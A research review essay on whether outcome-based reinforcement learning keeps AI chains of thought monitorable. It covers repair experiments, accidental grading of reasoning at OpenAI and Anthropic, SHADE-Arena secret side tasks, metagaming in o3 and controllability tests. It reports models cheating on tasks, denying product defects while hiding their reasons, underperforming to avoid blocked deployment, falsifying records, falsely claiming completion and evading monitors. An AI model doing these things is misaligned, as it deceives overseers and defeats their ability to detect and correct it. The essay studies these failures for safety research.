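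On the mathematics and Lean tasks, training on the task reward alone sharply reduced a monitor's accuracy. The models wrote what looked like real attempts at a problem and then produced an output that used the loophole. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, so this is direct evidence that outcome training can make a chain of thought misleading. The result fits the pattern in the paired-reward experiments, since a model can give a negative number without any written working. However, the mathematics prompts hinted at the loophole, and a comparable model rarely solved the problems, so the setting strongly favoured cheating.

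Rewarding the model for convincing the monitor that it wasn't cheating made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. When Anwar and colleagues then added the mutual-information reward, cheating disappeared during training on the programming task and never emerged on the mathematics task. On both tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as in a comparison run that used the true labels. On the Lean task, there was less cheating but still a noticeable amount. These results are averages over three seeds.

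A language model also rated the final chains from 0 to 4 for coverage, or how much of the reasoning behind the output they contain. On the programming task, coverage was 0.8 with the task reward, 1.7 with the monitor reward added and 2.6 with mutual information as well. Legibility was above 3.9 in every run, including those where the model fooled the monitor.

### Restoring damaged reasoning

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, a follow-up also led by Anwar and Bakker, tests whether the objective can repair reasoning that has already been damaged in three models. Training used no task reward, focused on each model's least informative chains, and limited how much the output following a given chain could change.

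| Cause of the damage | What the figures measure | Damaged | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for short correct answers | Monitorability rating on science questions, 0–4 | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Reward for evading a monitor while passing visible tests | Cheating programs that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents describing a monitor and a threat of shutdown | Deceptive answers that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

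The first model is the closest to ordinary outcome training, because its reward combined correctness with a length penalty. It also provides a small dose-response curve. On the science questions, its rating fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 steps and to 3.480 after 200. Ratings on two other question sets also fell, and on all three sets the drop over the second 100 steps was a little under 80% of the drop over the first. The run involved only about 3,200 attempts, if its batch size of 2 refers to questions. Three points are too few to establish the curve's shape, and the length penalty probably matters more here than the outcome reward.

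Repair recovered 56% of the loss on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%. A simpler reward for writing more was competitive with the new objective on this model. Much of the recovery may therefore come from having room to include more steps.

The researchers also measured whether the reasoning affected the model's answers. They looked for passages that changed the probability of a chain's own final answer by at least 10 percentage points. Before compression, 41.9% of the chains contained such a passage. The figure fell to 37.4% after compression and returned to 41.9% after repair. With only 198 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so neither the loss nor the recovery is clear on this measure.

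The gains in the other two models are much larger, but partly because the models' behaviour changed. The programming model cheated in 86% of its attempts before repair and 27% afterwards. Multiplying these rates by the share the monitor missed gives undetected cheating in about 85% of attempts before repair and 17% after. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cases, undetected cheating after repair would have been 26%, so most of the improvement came from the model cheating less.

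The paper calls this replacement, as opposed to revelation, in which the model keeps its behaviour but discloses it more. To find out how the replacement happened, the researchers gave chains from the repaired model to the damaged one. The damaged model wrote correct programs when it started from those chains, so repair had mainly changed which chains the model wrote rather than what it did after reading them.

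The third model played a customer-support agent with access to internal information about product defects. It had learned from documents, without any reward, to deny the defects and keep its reasons out of its chain of thought. Repair reduced denials from 56% to 24% of the attempts in which a defect existed, and the monitor caught nearly all the rest. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% to 2%.

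These results suggest that such damage isn't necessarily permanent. But none of the three models had lost monitorability through an outcome reward alone. The comparison for the programming model also omits its state before the damage, so it is unclear how much of the original monitorability returned. Nor does the paper establish how well the gains survive continued training. A closer test would apply the repair to the mathematics model whose reasoning became misleading under the task reward alone, then resume outcome training to see whether the loss comes back.

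### A reward with no measurable benefit

In their study of when an assistant should speak, Mendi and Bent multiplied the reward for a correct decision by 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed that decision, and they gave no reward for a wrong decision. They scored decisions with macro-F1, which gives speaking and staying silent equal weight even though silence is usually right.

The starting model scored 0.536, the model trained on accuracy alone 0.520, and the model trained with the faithfulness bonus 0.549. These differences were within the variation between repeated runs of the same objective, so Mendi and Bent treat the three as indistinguishable. They also sampled more varied attempts and trained for longer, which increased the effective training signal by an estimated factor of five to ten, but performance levelled off at the same point.

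The form of the bonus may explain part of this. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, they all earn zero with or without the bonus, so the bonus adds nothing when the model is confidently mistaken.

Mendi and Bent warn that with only one training run per objective, differences between seeds can look like effects of the reward. These differences could also hide a moderate benefit from the bonus, so their result doesn't show that faithfulness rewards never work.

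In the same study, Mendi and Bent saw a clearer effect when they trained a copy of the starting model to give its decision directly, without reasoning. Its score without reasoning rose from 0.096 to 0.620, but when it was allowed to reason first, it scored only 0.367, down from the starting model's 0.536. Training on results alone had made the model worse at using written reasoning, at least when it trained without writing any.

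### Learning the score

A model trained on a measure of faithfulness may learn to satisfy the measure without becoming more faithful. This is especially concerning when the same test is used both to reward the model and to evaluate it. Gui and colleagues measured their rise to 82.5% on training attempts, using the same criterion that filtered the updates. Pham and colleagues used different models to assign the reward and to judge the result, but one of the two judges had helped label the reward model's training data, and the other belongs to the same model family as another labeller.

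Gui and colleagues did run a more independent check on mathematics problems, using a language model to compare each sentence with a reference solution. Faithful steps in correctly solved grade-school problems rose from 52.3% with ordinary outcome training to 68.3% with their method. Accuracy was also 14.6 points higher, which may account for some of the rise if the percentages are shares of all steps, including those in incorrect solutions. The check also measures whether steps are valid rather than whether they are faithful.

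Anwar and colleagues tested the objection by telling a 120-billion-parameter model how its reward worked. In one prompt, they wrote that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, and in another they described the mutual-information estimate and how to exploit it.

| Reward | Prompt | Estimated mutual information | Chains stating the answer at least twice | Coverage, 0–4 |
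|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ordinary | 0.039 | 0.6% | 3.82 |
| Mutual information | Ordinary | 0.051 | 3.8% | 3.81 |
| Mutual information | Says predictability pays | 0.064 | 55.1% | 3.52 |
| Mutual information | Explains how to exploit the estimate | 0.058 | 26.0% | 3.81 |

A judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of the chains, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that it made no meaningful difference to the estimate. However, the table suggests that gaming may have mattered. Telling the model that predictability is rewarded raised the estimate by 0.013, about as much as switching from the task reward to the mutual-information reward did under the ordinary prompt. Coverage also fell, and more than half of the chains repeated the answer. The model's accuracy differed between these runs, which may explain part of the increase.

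Copying the answer doesn't seem to account for the repairs, though. *Monitorability Is Trainable* deleted the copied answers from the chains and scored them again, which hardly changed the results. Chains that had never contained a copy were also easier to monitor than before.

A private code would be harder to detect. Because the reward uses the model's own probabilities, text that only the model can interpret earns as much as plain English. The limit on how outputs can change after a given chain is meant to discourage such codes, since the starting model would not respond to them in the same way. The limit can't rule codes out, but it did reduce false alarms. When the researchers removed it for the programming model, the monitor caught more cheating (54.5%) but wrongly flagged 20% of honest programs, compared with 4% with the limit.

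Tests that weren't part of the reward gave mixed results. For the programming and customer-support models, cutting the chain short changed the outcome more after training than before, and a judge found that outputs agreed more often with the reasoning. Both are signs of greater faithfulness. The researchers also applied the objective to an undamaged 7-billion-parameter model and gave it harmful requests. On one set, a monitor used partial chains to predict whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75%. The model less often wrote a plan to comply that it then failed to follow, so its reasoning predicted its behaviour better, but the measured influence of the reasoning on the response did not increase.

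## Accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the rewards, and most of the models were small. OpenAI and Anthropic have also mistakenly used rewards that could depend on the chain of thought when training some of their largest models. These runs were far larger than any published experiment, but nobody designed them to answer a research question, and OpenAI treats the size of its runs as commercially sensitive.

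### The affected training runs

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models grading its reinforcement learning had been able to read the chains of thought of the models in training. The fault affected several models up to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found it after building a system to detect such exposure automatically and running it on past training. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood staff commented on a draft of OpenAI's account before publication.

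Anthropic had reported a similar error a month earlier, in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote that its reward code could read the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. The error occurred in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, in office work, and in a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's review applies the 8% to all three models, but Anthropic gave that figure only for Mythos Preview.

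Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) revised the estimate and added newer models. The August figures below come from a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Model | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | affected, no share given | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | affected, no share given | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 1.4% |
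| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – | 2.7% |

The August figures include only exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may be why the share for Mythos Preview fell. Mowshowitz treats the figures as lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledges that it found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to grading, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so. For Opus 4.6, a technical error affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

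These shares don't measure how strongly training influenced the reasoning. A grading program can receive the chain of thought without using it, in which case the reward still depends only on the result. But if a language model reads the chain of thought and lowers the score because of its contents, the reward penalises the reasoning. Anthropic says its reward code included preference models (models trained to score responses as people would) in some of the affected episodes, so at least some of the exposure probably influenced rewards.

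### OpenAI's evidence that little changed

OpenAI compared the grader's scores with and without access to the chain of thought. According to Redwood Research, the two sets of scores agreed about as often as those from two graders that both lacked access and had slightly different prompts. Access to the chain of thought therefore had no easily measurable effect on rewards.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score that combines results from a suite of tests and comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier paper by its researchers. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the fault and found no effect on the score. This is the closest either company has come to a control run, but OpenAI did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

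OpenAI has added monitorability results for GPT-5.4 Thinking to that model's documentation. It has also released test data and code for measuring monitorability, so outsiders can run many of the tests on released models. To check whether monitorability scores changed during the affected training, they would also need the checkpoints from before and after it.

OpenAI ran several experiments to test how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. The amounts of training it used were not enough to change any of the properties it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. All but one of the experiments put grading pressure on more samples than the training of any affected released model had. Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but expects other properties to change at different speeds.

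The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI. They estimate that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused about deploying the models. They also see about a 3% chance that the training taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things.

These judgements depend partly on trusting OpenAI. The review calls OpenAI's account very reasonable if one assumes the missing details are favourable, but unconvincing if one assumes the company reported selectively. Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has had similar limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the METR review, though it made no redactions.

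### Effects too small or too rare to measure

Comparing graders can't detect a very small influence from the chain of thought. If two graders without access to it disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ, another 1% of disagreement caused by reading it could go unnoticed. Redwood Research thinks small effects are plausible before seeing the evidence, so ruling out a 1% effect would still leave a notable chance of an effect of around 0.1%.

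A monitorability score can also stay steady while a rare behavior changes. In one scenario from the review, the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those attempts. The model learns to leave such goals out of its chain of thought, but the rest of its reasoning doesn't change, so the score stays the same.

Such a penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, which is 0.0015%, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The review gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. In a hypothetical run of 100 million attempts, 1,500 would be penalised.

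OpenAI may be able to rule this scenario out. If 0.1% of affected attempts mentioned such goals, reading 3,000 randomly chosen attempts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

Even in this scenario, the chain of thought would probably still show when the model was trying to do something damaging. Researchers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. A monitor that blocks harmful actions might work as well as before, but the chain of thought would mislead researchers studying the model's motives.

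### Converting a weak influence into a dose

The amount of training needed for a weak influence to do damage depends on the size of the run. Redwood Research roughly estimates that a weak influence on *N* samples changes the reasoning about as much as a full influence on a small fraction of that number.

The training formula shows why. Let *R*(*y*) be the reward for the result, *g*(*c*) the grader's preference about the chain of thought, and ε the strength of that preference. The total reward is *R*(*y*) + ε*g*(*c*). The gradient is linear in the reward, so the grader's preference contributes its own term,

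ε E[*g*(*c*) ∇log π(*c*|*x*)].

If each update is small, *N* attempts add up to about ε*N* times the average push that *g* would give at full strength. A million attempts with an ε of 0.001 would then have about the same effect as 1,000 attempts with an ε of 1.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, Redwood Research supposes that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. It takes 1.5% as the affected share and assumes that reading the chain of thought reversed 1% of the grader's scores from best to worst. That gives

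1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

of training at full influence. If the grader reversed only 0.1% of scores, the equivalent would be 150 million tokens.

Each attempt earns one reward regardless of length, so the number of attempts may be a better guide than the number of tokens. At 4,096 tokens per attempt, 1.5 billion tokens is about 366,000 attempts. At 40,000 tokens, it is 37,500. In the research note on output penalties, a single run of 40,000 episodes removed most mentions of reading the checking program from a small model's chain of thought. OpenAI's test might therefore have been unable to detect an amount of training that has had visible effects elsewhere.

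But the penalty in that experiment targeted one common kind of content, whereas a general grader's preferences might have opposing effects on different tasks and largely cancel out. The ten trillion tokens and the 1% are also assumptions, chosen to give a high estimate.

The conversion between strength and duration can apply even if faithfulness doesn't fall in proportion to the dose. For example, the reasoning might stay the same up to 100,000 full-strength attempts and then change abruptly. The same change would then be expected after 10 million attempts at a hundredth of the strength.

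### What linearity requires

Redwood Research says it would expect this scaling from basic policy gradients with small learning rates, and that it knows of no strong evidence against it. It adds that teams training frontier models probably know much more. Several common features of training could prevent this scaling from holding.

One is standardising rewards among attempts at the same problem. If eight attempts all solve a problem and the grader takes 0.01 off one of them because of its reasoning, standardisation gives that attempt −2.65 and the others +0.38. A deduction of 0.5 would produce the same numbers. On problems that a model always solves, a weak preference therefore has as much effect as a strong one, and the linear estimate is too low. Optimisers that rescale the update for each parameter can have a similar effect on parameters that the task reward barely changes.

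A KL penalty can make the estimate too high, because it limits how far a small loss of reward can shift the model. If mentioning something lowers reward by 0.01 on average and the penalty's strength λ is 0.05, the odds of a mention fall by 18% and no further, however long training continues. A full-strength preference could lower the odds much more in a short run.

The conversion also assumes that the rest of training doesn't alter the effect of grading the reasoning. But the task reward keeps changing the model throughout a long training run, and it could overwrite the effect of early grading or build on it. The effect of grading near the end has less time to fade, which is why Redwood Research thinks that the tiny exposure in Opus 4.6 could still have affected its behaviour.

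Training also pushes less on what the model seldom does. In a toy model like the earlier one for leaked answers, halving the frequency of something that appears in 0.1% of attempts takes about 200 times as long as halving that of something that appears in half of them. But in a real network, different kinds of content share parameters, so a rare admission could also disappear quickly as a side effect of pressure on something more common. An experiment on common properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, therefore can't show how much training is safe for rare ones.

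Researchers could test all of this on a small model by training one copy at full influence, a second at a tenth of the influence for ten times as long, and a third at a hundredth for a hundred times as long. If the conversion holds, all three should end with similar reasoning. A fourth copy, trained as long as the third but with no influence on the reasoning, would show how much of the change came from the task reward.

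### Signs of a change in Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model better at keeping secrets. A result from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, is consistent with this. On attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

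Other tests did not show the same change. On a similar private test that Anthropic considers closer to its internal use, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or below Claude Opus, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret over a long conversation. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it was not relying on a code hidden in the wording. But mathematics was not one of the three areas named in the April account, though it may have been part of the small science and engineering set.

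Mowshowitz reads the August report as saying that the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, based on SHADE-Arena, but that there was no sign of its reasoning becoming less faithful. A second commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), makes the weaker observation that the model with the highest exposure was also noticeably better at hiding misbehaviour from monitors that read its reasoning. A model can get better at leaving things out when it has a reason to, which makes it harder to monitor, while its ordinary reasoning stays as faithful as before.

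The table of exposed shares can't be read as a dose-response experiment because the models differ in more than exposure. Mythos Preview had about 25 times the exposed share of Opus 4.6 and did better on SHADE-Arena, but it is also much more capable, and Anthropic has not reported training a copy of it without the fault. The share also depends on the total number of episodes, which may differ between models, so a model with a smaller exposed share could have had more exposed episodes.

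Anthropic names two other possible causes. First, Mythos Preview learned early in training to imitate reasoning from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Second, Mythos Preview's replies to users sometimes include text that resembles its private reasoning, and training on those replies may have taught it to make its private reasoning more presentable too.

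The first of these causes affects how to interpret any later loss of faithfulness. Demonstrations that look like good reasoning can pass on an earlier model's habit of leaving things out, so a model's reasoning may already be partly unfaithful when outcome training begins. Redwood Research raises the same concern about OpenAI, which sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do. Greenblatt thinks this is largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised the chain of thought, more through spillover from rewards for the output than through accidental grading, since Claude models don't strongly separate private reasoning from their replies. The review of OpenAI's account likewise describes spillover and inherited habits as plausibly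 more important than a small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing too much on preventing such accidents.

A reader of Redwood Research's post on Anthropic suggested that the company could test whether Mythos Preview controls its reasoning differently on programming tasks. The April account limited the error to three other areas of work, so the reward code had not read the model's reasoning on those tasks. Programming differs from office work in many other ways, so the same comparison in Opus 4.6, which had much less exposure, would be a useful baseline. A larger gap between the two kinds of task in Mythos Preview would suggest that the exposure had an effect. Finding no gap would be harder to interpret, because a habit learned on office tasks might carry over to programming.

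### Finding exposure before it matters

Redwood Research staff estimate that Anthropic should have needed only a few person-hours to notice the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks for a process to screen for faulty tasks before training Mythos Preview. They suggest inspecting 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code.

If 8% of episodes are exposed, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one exposed episode. The chance is 18% if the rate is 0.2%, the August figure for Opus 4.6, and 1% if the rate is 0.01%. A manual check would therefore probably have worked for Mythos Preview, but the revised figures weaken the claim that such a check would have caught the fault in Opus 4.6.

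Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test that replaces the chain of thought in a finished attempt, leaves everything else the same, and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, it depends on the reasoning. Running the test on enough attempts would also estimate how strong that dependence is, which cannot be measured from the shares of exposed episodes.

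The behaviour of the two companies' models had not revealed the accidental grading. Before OpenAI disclosed it, Redwood Research had praised the company for apparently not optimising its models' chains of thought, partly because the models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. OpenAI found the problem by scanning its training records. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, Anthropic is now hiding reasoning from its graders by default and adding tripwires to detect any that gets through.

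## Comparisons across released frontier models

Outsiders can't rerun a company's training, but they can compare the models it releases. These comparisons cover much larger models than the published checkpoint studies do. Their weakness is that released models differ in many ways at once. A newer model has usually had more outcome training than its predecessor, but it may also have a new architecture, better pretraining (the first stage, where a model learns to predict text), and more training on text written by earlier models.

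Suppose three successive generations of a model score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for monitorability, and each had ten times the outcome training and ten times the pretraining of the one before. Outcome training could explain the whole loss of 0.1 per generation, or none of it. It could also have raised the score by 0.1 each time while pretraining lowered it by 0.2. Adding a fourth generation wouldn't separate the two effects if both amounts kept rising together.

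### Readable and unreadable reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluated the legibility of 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models were notably more legible.

One might expect this contrast between garbled reasoning and a clear answer when the reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. But Claude models also learned to reason at length, and their reasoning is readable, so that kind of training doesn't inevitably produce unreadable text. However, if Ryan Greenblatt is right that Anthropic's training has in effect optimised the chain of thought, Claude's reasoning could be easy to read because training made it presentable, and it might leave more out.

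Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning. Legibility also fell as questions got harder, which is a problem for monitoring because people often most want to check the reasoning on hard tasks.

The unreadable text may do something useful. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility, accuracy fell by 53%. They discuss several explanations, including steganography (a hidden code), vestigial tokens (leftovers that no longer serve a purpose) and artifacts of training. Vestigial tokens are plausible because the update formula also reinforces tokens that didn't help, but they wouldn't explain the lost accuracy on their own. Cutting a chain also removes everything after the cut, so some of the loss may come from the model having fewer tokens to reason with.

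A badly configured setup can also make R1 lapse into strings of unrelated words, but this affects its answers as well as its reasoning. The coherent answers in the 14-model study are therefore some evidence against bad configuration as the explanation.

### Odd wording in OpenAI's checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids differences between companies. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed the reasoning model o3 through part of its capability training, the reinforcement learning meant to make it better at tasks, before any safety training. The model wrote more and more about how its work might be graded or watched, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. When tested on whether it behaved as intended, it recognised such a test in 20.6% of attempts, up from 2%.

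Some words also changed their meaning. The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early in this training, but later it used them more often and increasingly to refer to a grader or overseer outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms. Such changes are harder to detect than R1's random characters, because a chain that uses ordinary words in a private sense could get a high legibility rating and still mislead a reader.

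Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, since on one test metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same. This is unusually good evidence about a large model, because the checkpoints come from a single training run. But there is no copy trained for as long on a different reward, so we can't tell how much of the change came from outcome rewards.

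OpenAI's models also sometimes repeat words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" with no clear meaning. One researcher had attributed this entirely to capability training, but later found the repetition less extreme in checkpoints from before safety training. Some of it was still present in o3 at that stage. In one chain of thought from late in capability training, "(makes illusions)" interrupts a sentence about the final reward. Capability training may therefore have produced mild repetition that later training made worse. The researcher cautions that these cases don't show that safety training necessarily damages legibility.

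Later training also changed how often o3 wrote about graders and oversight, but not in a consistent direction.

| Test | Metagaming, late in capability training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – |
| Underperforming when a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
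| Falsifying records to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

On the last test, the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing about the grader while still taking it into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are working on ways to tell these two explanations apart. Someone who tested only the released o3 would see the combined effect of both stages, which on the record-falsification test would hide most of the metagaming that appeared during capability training.

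### Solving problems without written steps

Outcome training favors informative reasoning when a model needs the written steps to reach the right answer. One indirect measure of monitorability is therefore how hard a problem the model can solve without writing anything first. Researchers usually express this difficulty as the time a person would need to solve the problem, not the time the model takes.

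In its pre-release tests, the UK AI Security Institute has tracked how well models solve problems without written steps. Without them, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. The previous best among tested models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty.

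*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks from 37 benchmarks to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few failures to locate that length. The 31 benchmarks with short answers gave an estimate of 150 minutes, with a plausible range from 13 minutes to well beyond the longest tasks.

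To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A reader objected that Astra might well solve some two-hour tasks, and preferred to say only that the figure was probably above 8 minutes.

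The fitted curve supports this objection. It gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes as approximately

1 / (1 + (*t*/18.7)^0.55).

The success rate on the fitted curve is about 26% for a two-hour task and about 4% for a 96-hour task, although fitting the curve required assuming 0% for both. The curve is also so shallow that success reaches 80% only on tasks of about a minute and a half, so "19 minutes" doesn't mean that the model reliably handles anything shorter.

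A single figure also hides large differences between subjects. Estimated separately for each benchmark, the halfway point was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, a minute and a half for sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle that combines sudoku with arithmetic. The mathematics figure is within a factor of two of the institute's, but it would be a poor guide to how much the model needs to write on other tasks.

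A further test shows that text can help a model without containing any reasoning. When the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics problem, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%, although the numbers had nothing to do with the problems. This is probably because a network performs some computation at every token it reads, so the extra tokens allowed more computation. R1's garbled passages might help in the same way, in which case they would contain no message to decode. But on a test of numerical scheming problems, adding even 10 numbers lowered accuracy by about 14 points.

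These tests measure what a model can do, not how it usually works. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when allowed to, and report its steps accurately. But outcome training would do less to preserve that behavior in such a model.

### Control over the content of the reasoning

The second indirect measure is controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when a user asks would probably struggle to keep a bad intention out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test with over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction, such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word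 to each sentence.

Thirteen reasoning models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. In two open families, larger models complied somewhat more often than smaller ones, though the gains shrank as size increased.

OpenAI also found that control fell when models reasoned for longer and when they had more post-training. In one reinforcement learning run on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the control score fell more than tenfold. This looked encouraging for outcome training, since the model seemed to be losing an ability it would need to hide its reasoning.

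Eight months later, the trend had apparently reversed. OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can each increase controllability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes an OpenAI statement that GPT-6 Astra had become more controllable and that the company was still trying to understand why.

Both findings can be true. The March result includes a particular run on a small model, and the November result concerns what reinforcement learning can do. OpenAI does not directly reconcile the two in either study's summary, but there are two plausible explanations.

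The first is the length of the reasoning. Suppose a model breaks an instruction in 1% of its sentences, independently of one another. A chain of 50 sentences then has a 61% chance of complying throughout, and a chain of 500 sentences has a 0.7% chance. Reinforcement learning often makes chains longer, so it could make the score collapse even if the model's control over each sentence stayed the same or improved. If training halved the error rate to 0.5% but made the chain ten times as long, compliance would still fall from 61% to 8%.

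The institute's results fit this account. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, as 凤凰网 reports, but doing so consistently remains very difficult over reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. A lower error rate per sentence would produce both results. To test this, researchers could compare checkpoints on chains of equal length, or report the error rate per thousand tokens alongside the share of fully compliant chains.

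The second explanation is that the runs teach different things. The Olmo run started from a base model, without an imitation stage, and trained it on mathematics, where following a user's instructions about wording earns no reward. A large commercial run includes many kinds of task, some of which presumably reward following instructions closely.

An experiment by METR (2026) suggests that such training can carry over to the reasoning. Fine-tuning models on instructions from a similar test, ReasonIF, raised their compliance on OpenAI's test by an average of 5.9%. The increase was 5.0% without the one instruction type that closely resembled a type in ReasonIF. METR adds that the tests' similar structure may make the transfer look broader than it is, and that the effect on longer, multi-turn tasks is unclear.

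Greater control doesn't necessarily mean less disclosure. In the small-model checkpoint study, instruction-following data gave the largest early gain in monitorability. A model that pays more attention to its prompt might obey an instruction to omit a word, but also mention a hint more readily when it hasn't been told not to. The institute limits its result to explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

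### What else changed between models

In 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported researchers' concern that changes in training procedures, data sources and scale could all weaken monitorability. Astra may combine several of these changes. Astra's model card describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to the technology news site The Stack. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs are unlikely to fully explain the gap. The comparison doesn't show which difference between the two models caused it.

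Size is one possible explanation for the differences between models. In the comparisons above, larger models wrote less readable reasoning and had more control over it. Larger models in the same family may also have learned more from the same training data, so neither result isolates size completely, but both show that a difference between models needn't come from additional outcome training.

There is more specific evidence for better pretraining. Its usual measure is perplexity,

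exp(−average log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that finished models whose base models had lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI's lifecycle study also links lower perplexity to this ability.

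That relationship makes pretraining a strong candidate for the cause of the rise in silent problem-solving. But like other comparisons of finished models, the correlation could be confounded, because developers may give their best base models the most outcome training. Measuring the ability in base models, before any reinforcement learning, would avoid this problem. draganover calls on all the leading developers to publish, as OpenAI has, how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task the models can do without writing out their reasoning.

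Architecture could matter even if the training stays the same. A standard Transformer passes each token through its layers once, which limits how many calculations it can perform in sequence before it has to write something. A looped Transformer passes each token through some of its layers repeatedly. A 60-layer network that used every layer four times could perform 240 layers' worth of computation in sequence before writing a token. Astra is reportedly a looped model, and draganover argues that looping can add to the effect of lower perplexity. An architectural change would fit the abrupt rise from 6 minutes to 40, but so would a large improvement in pretraining.

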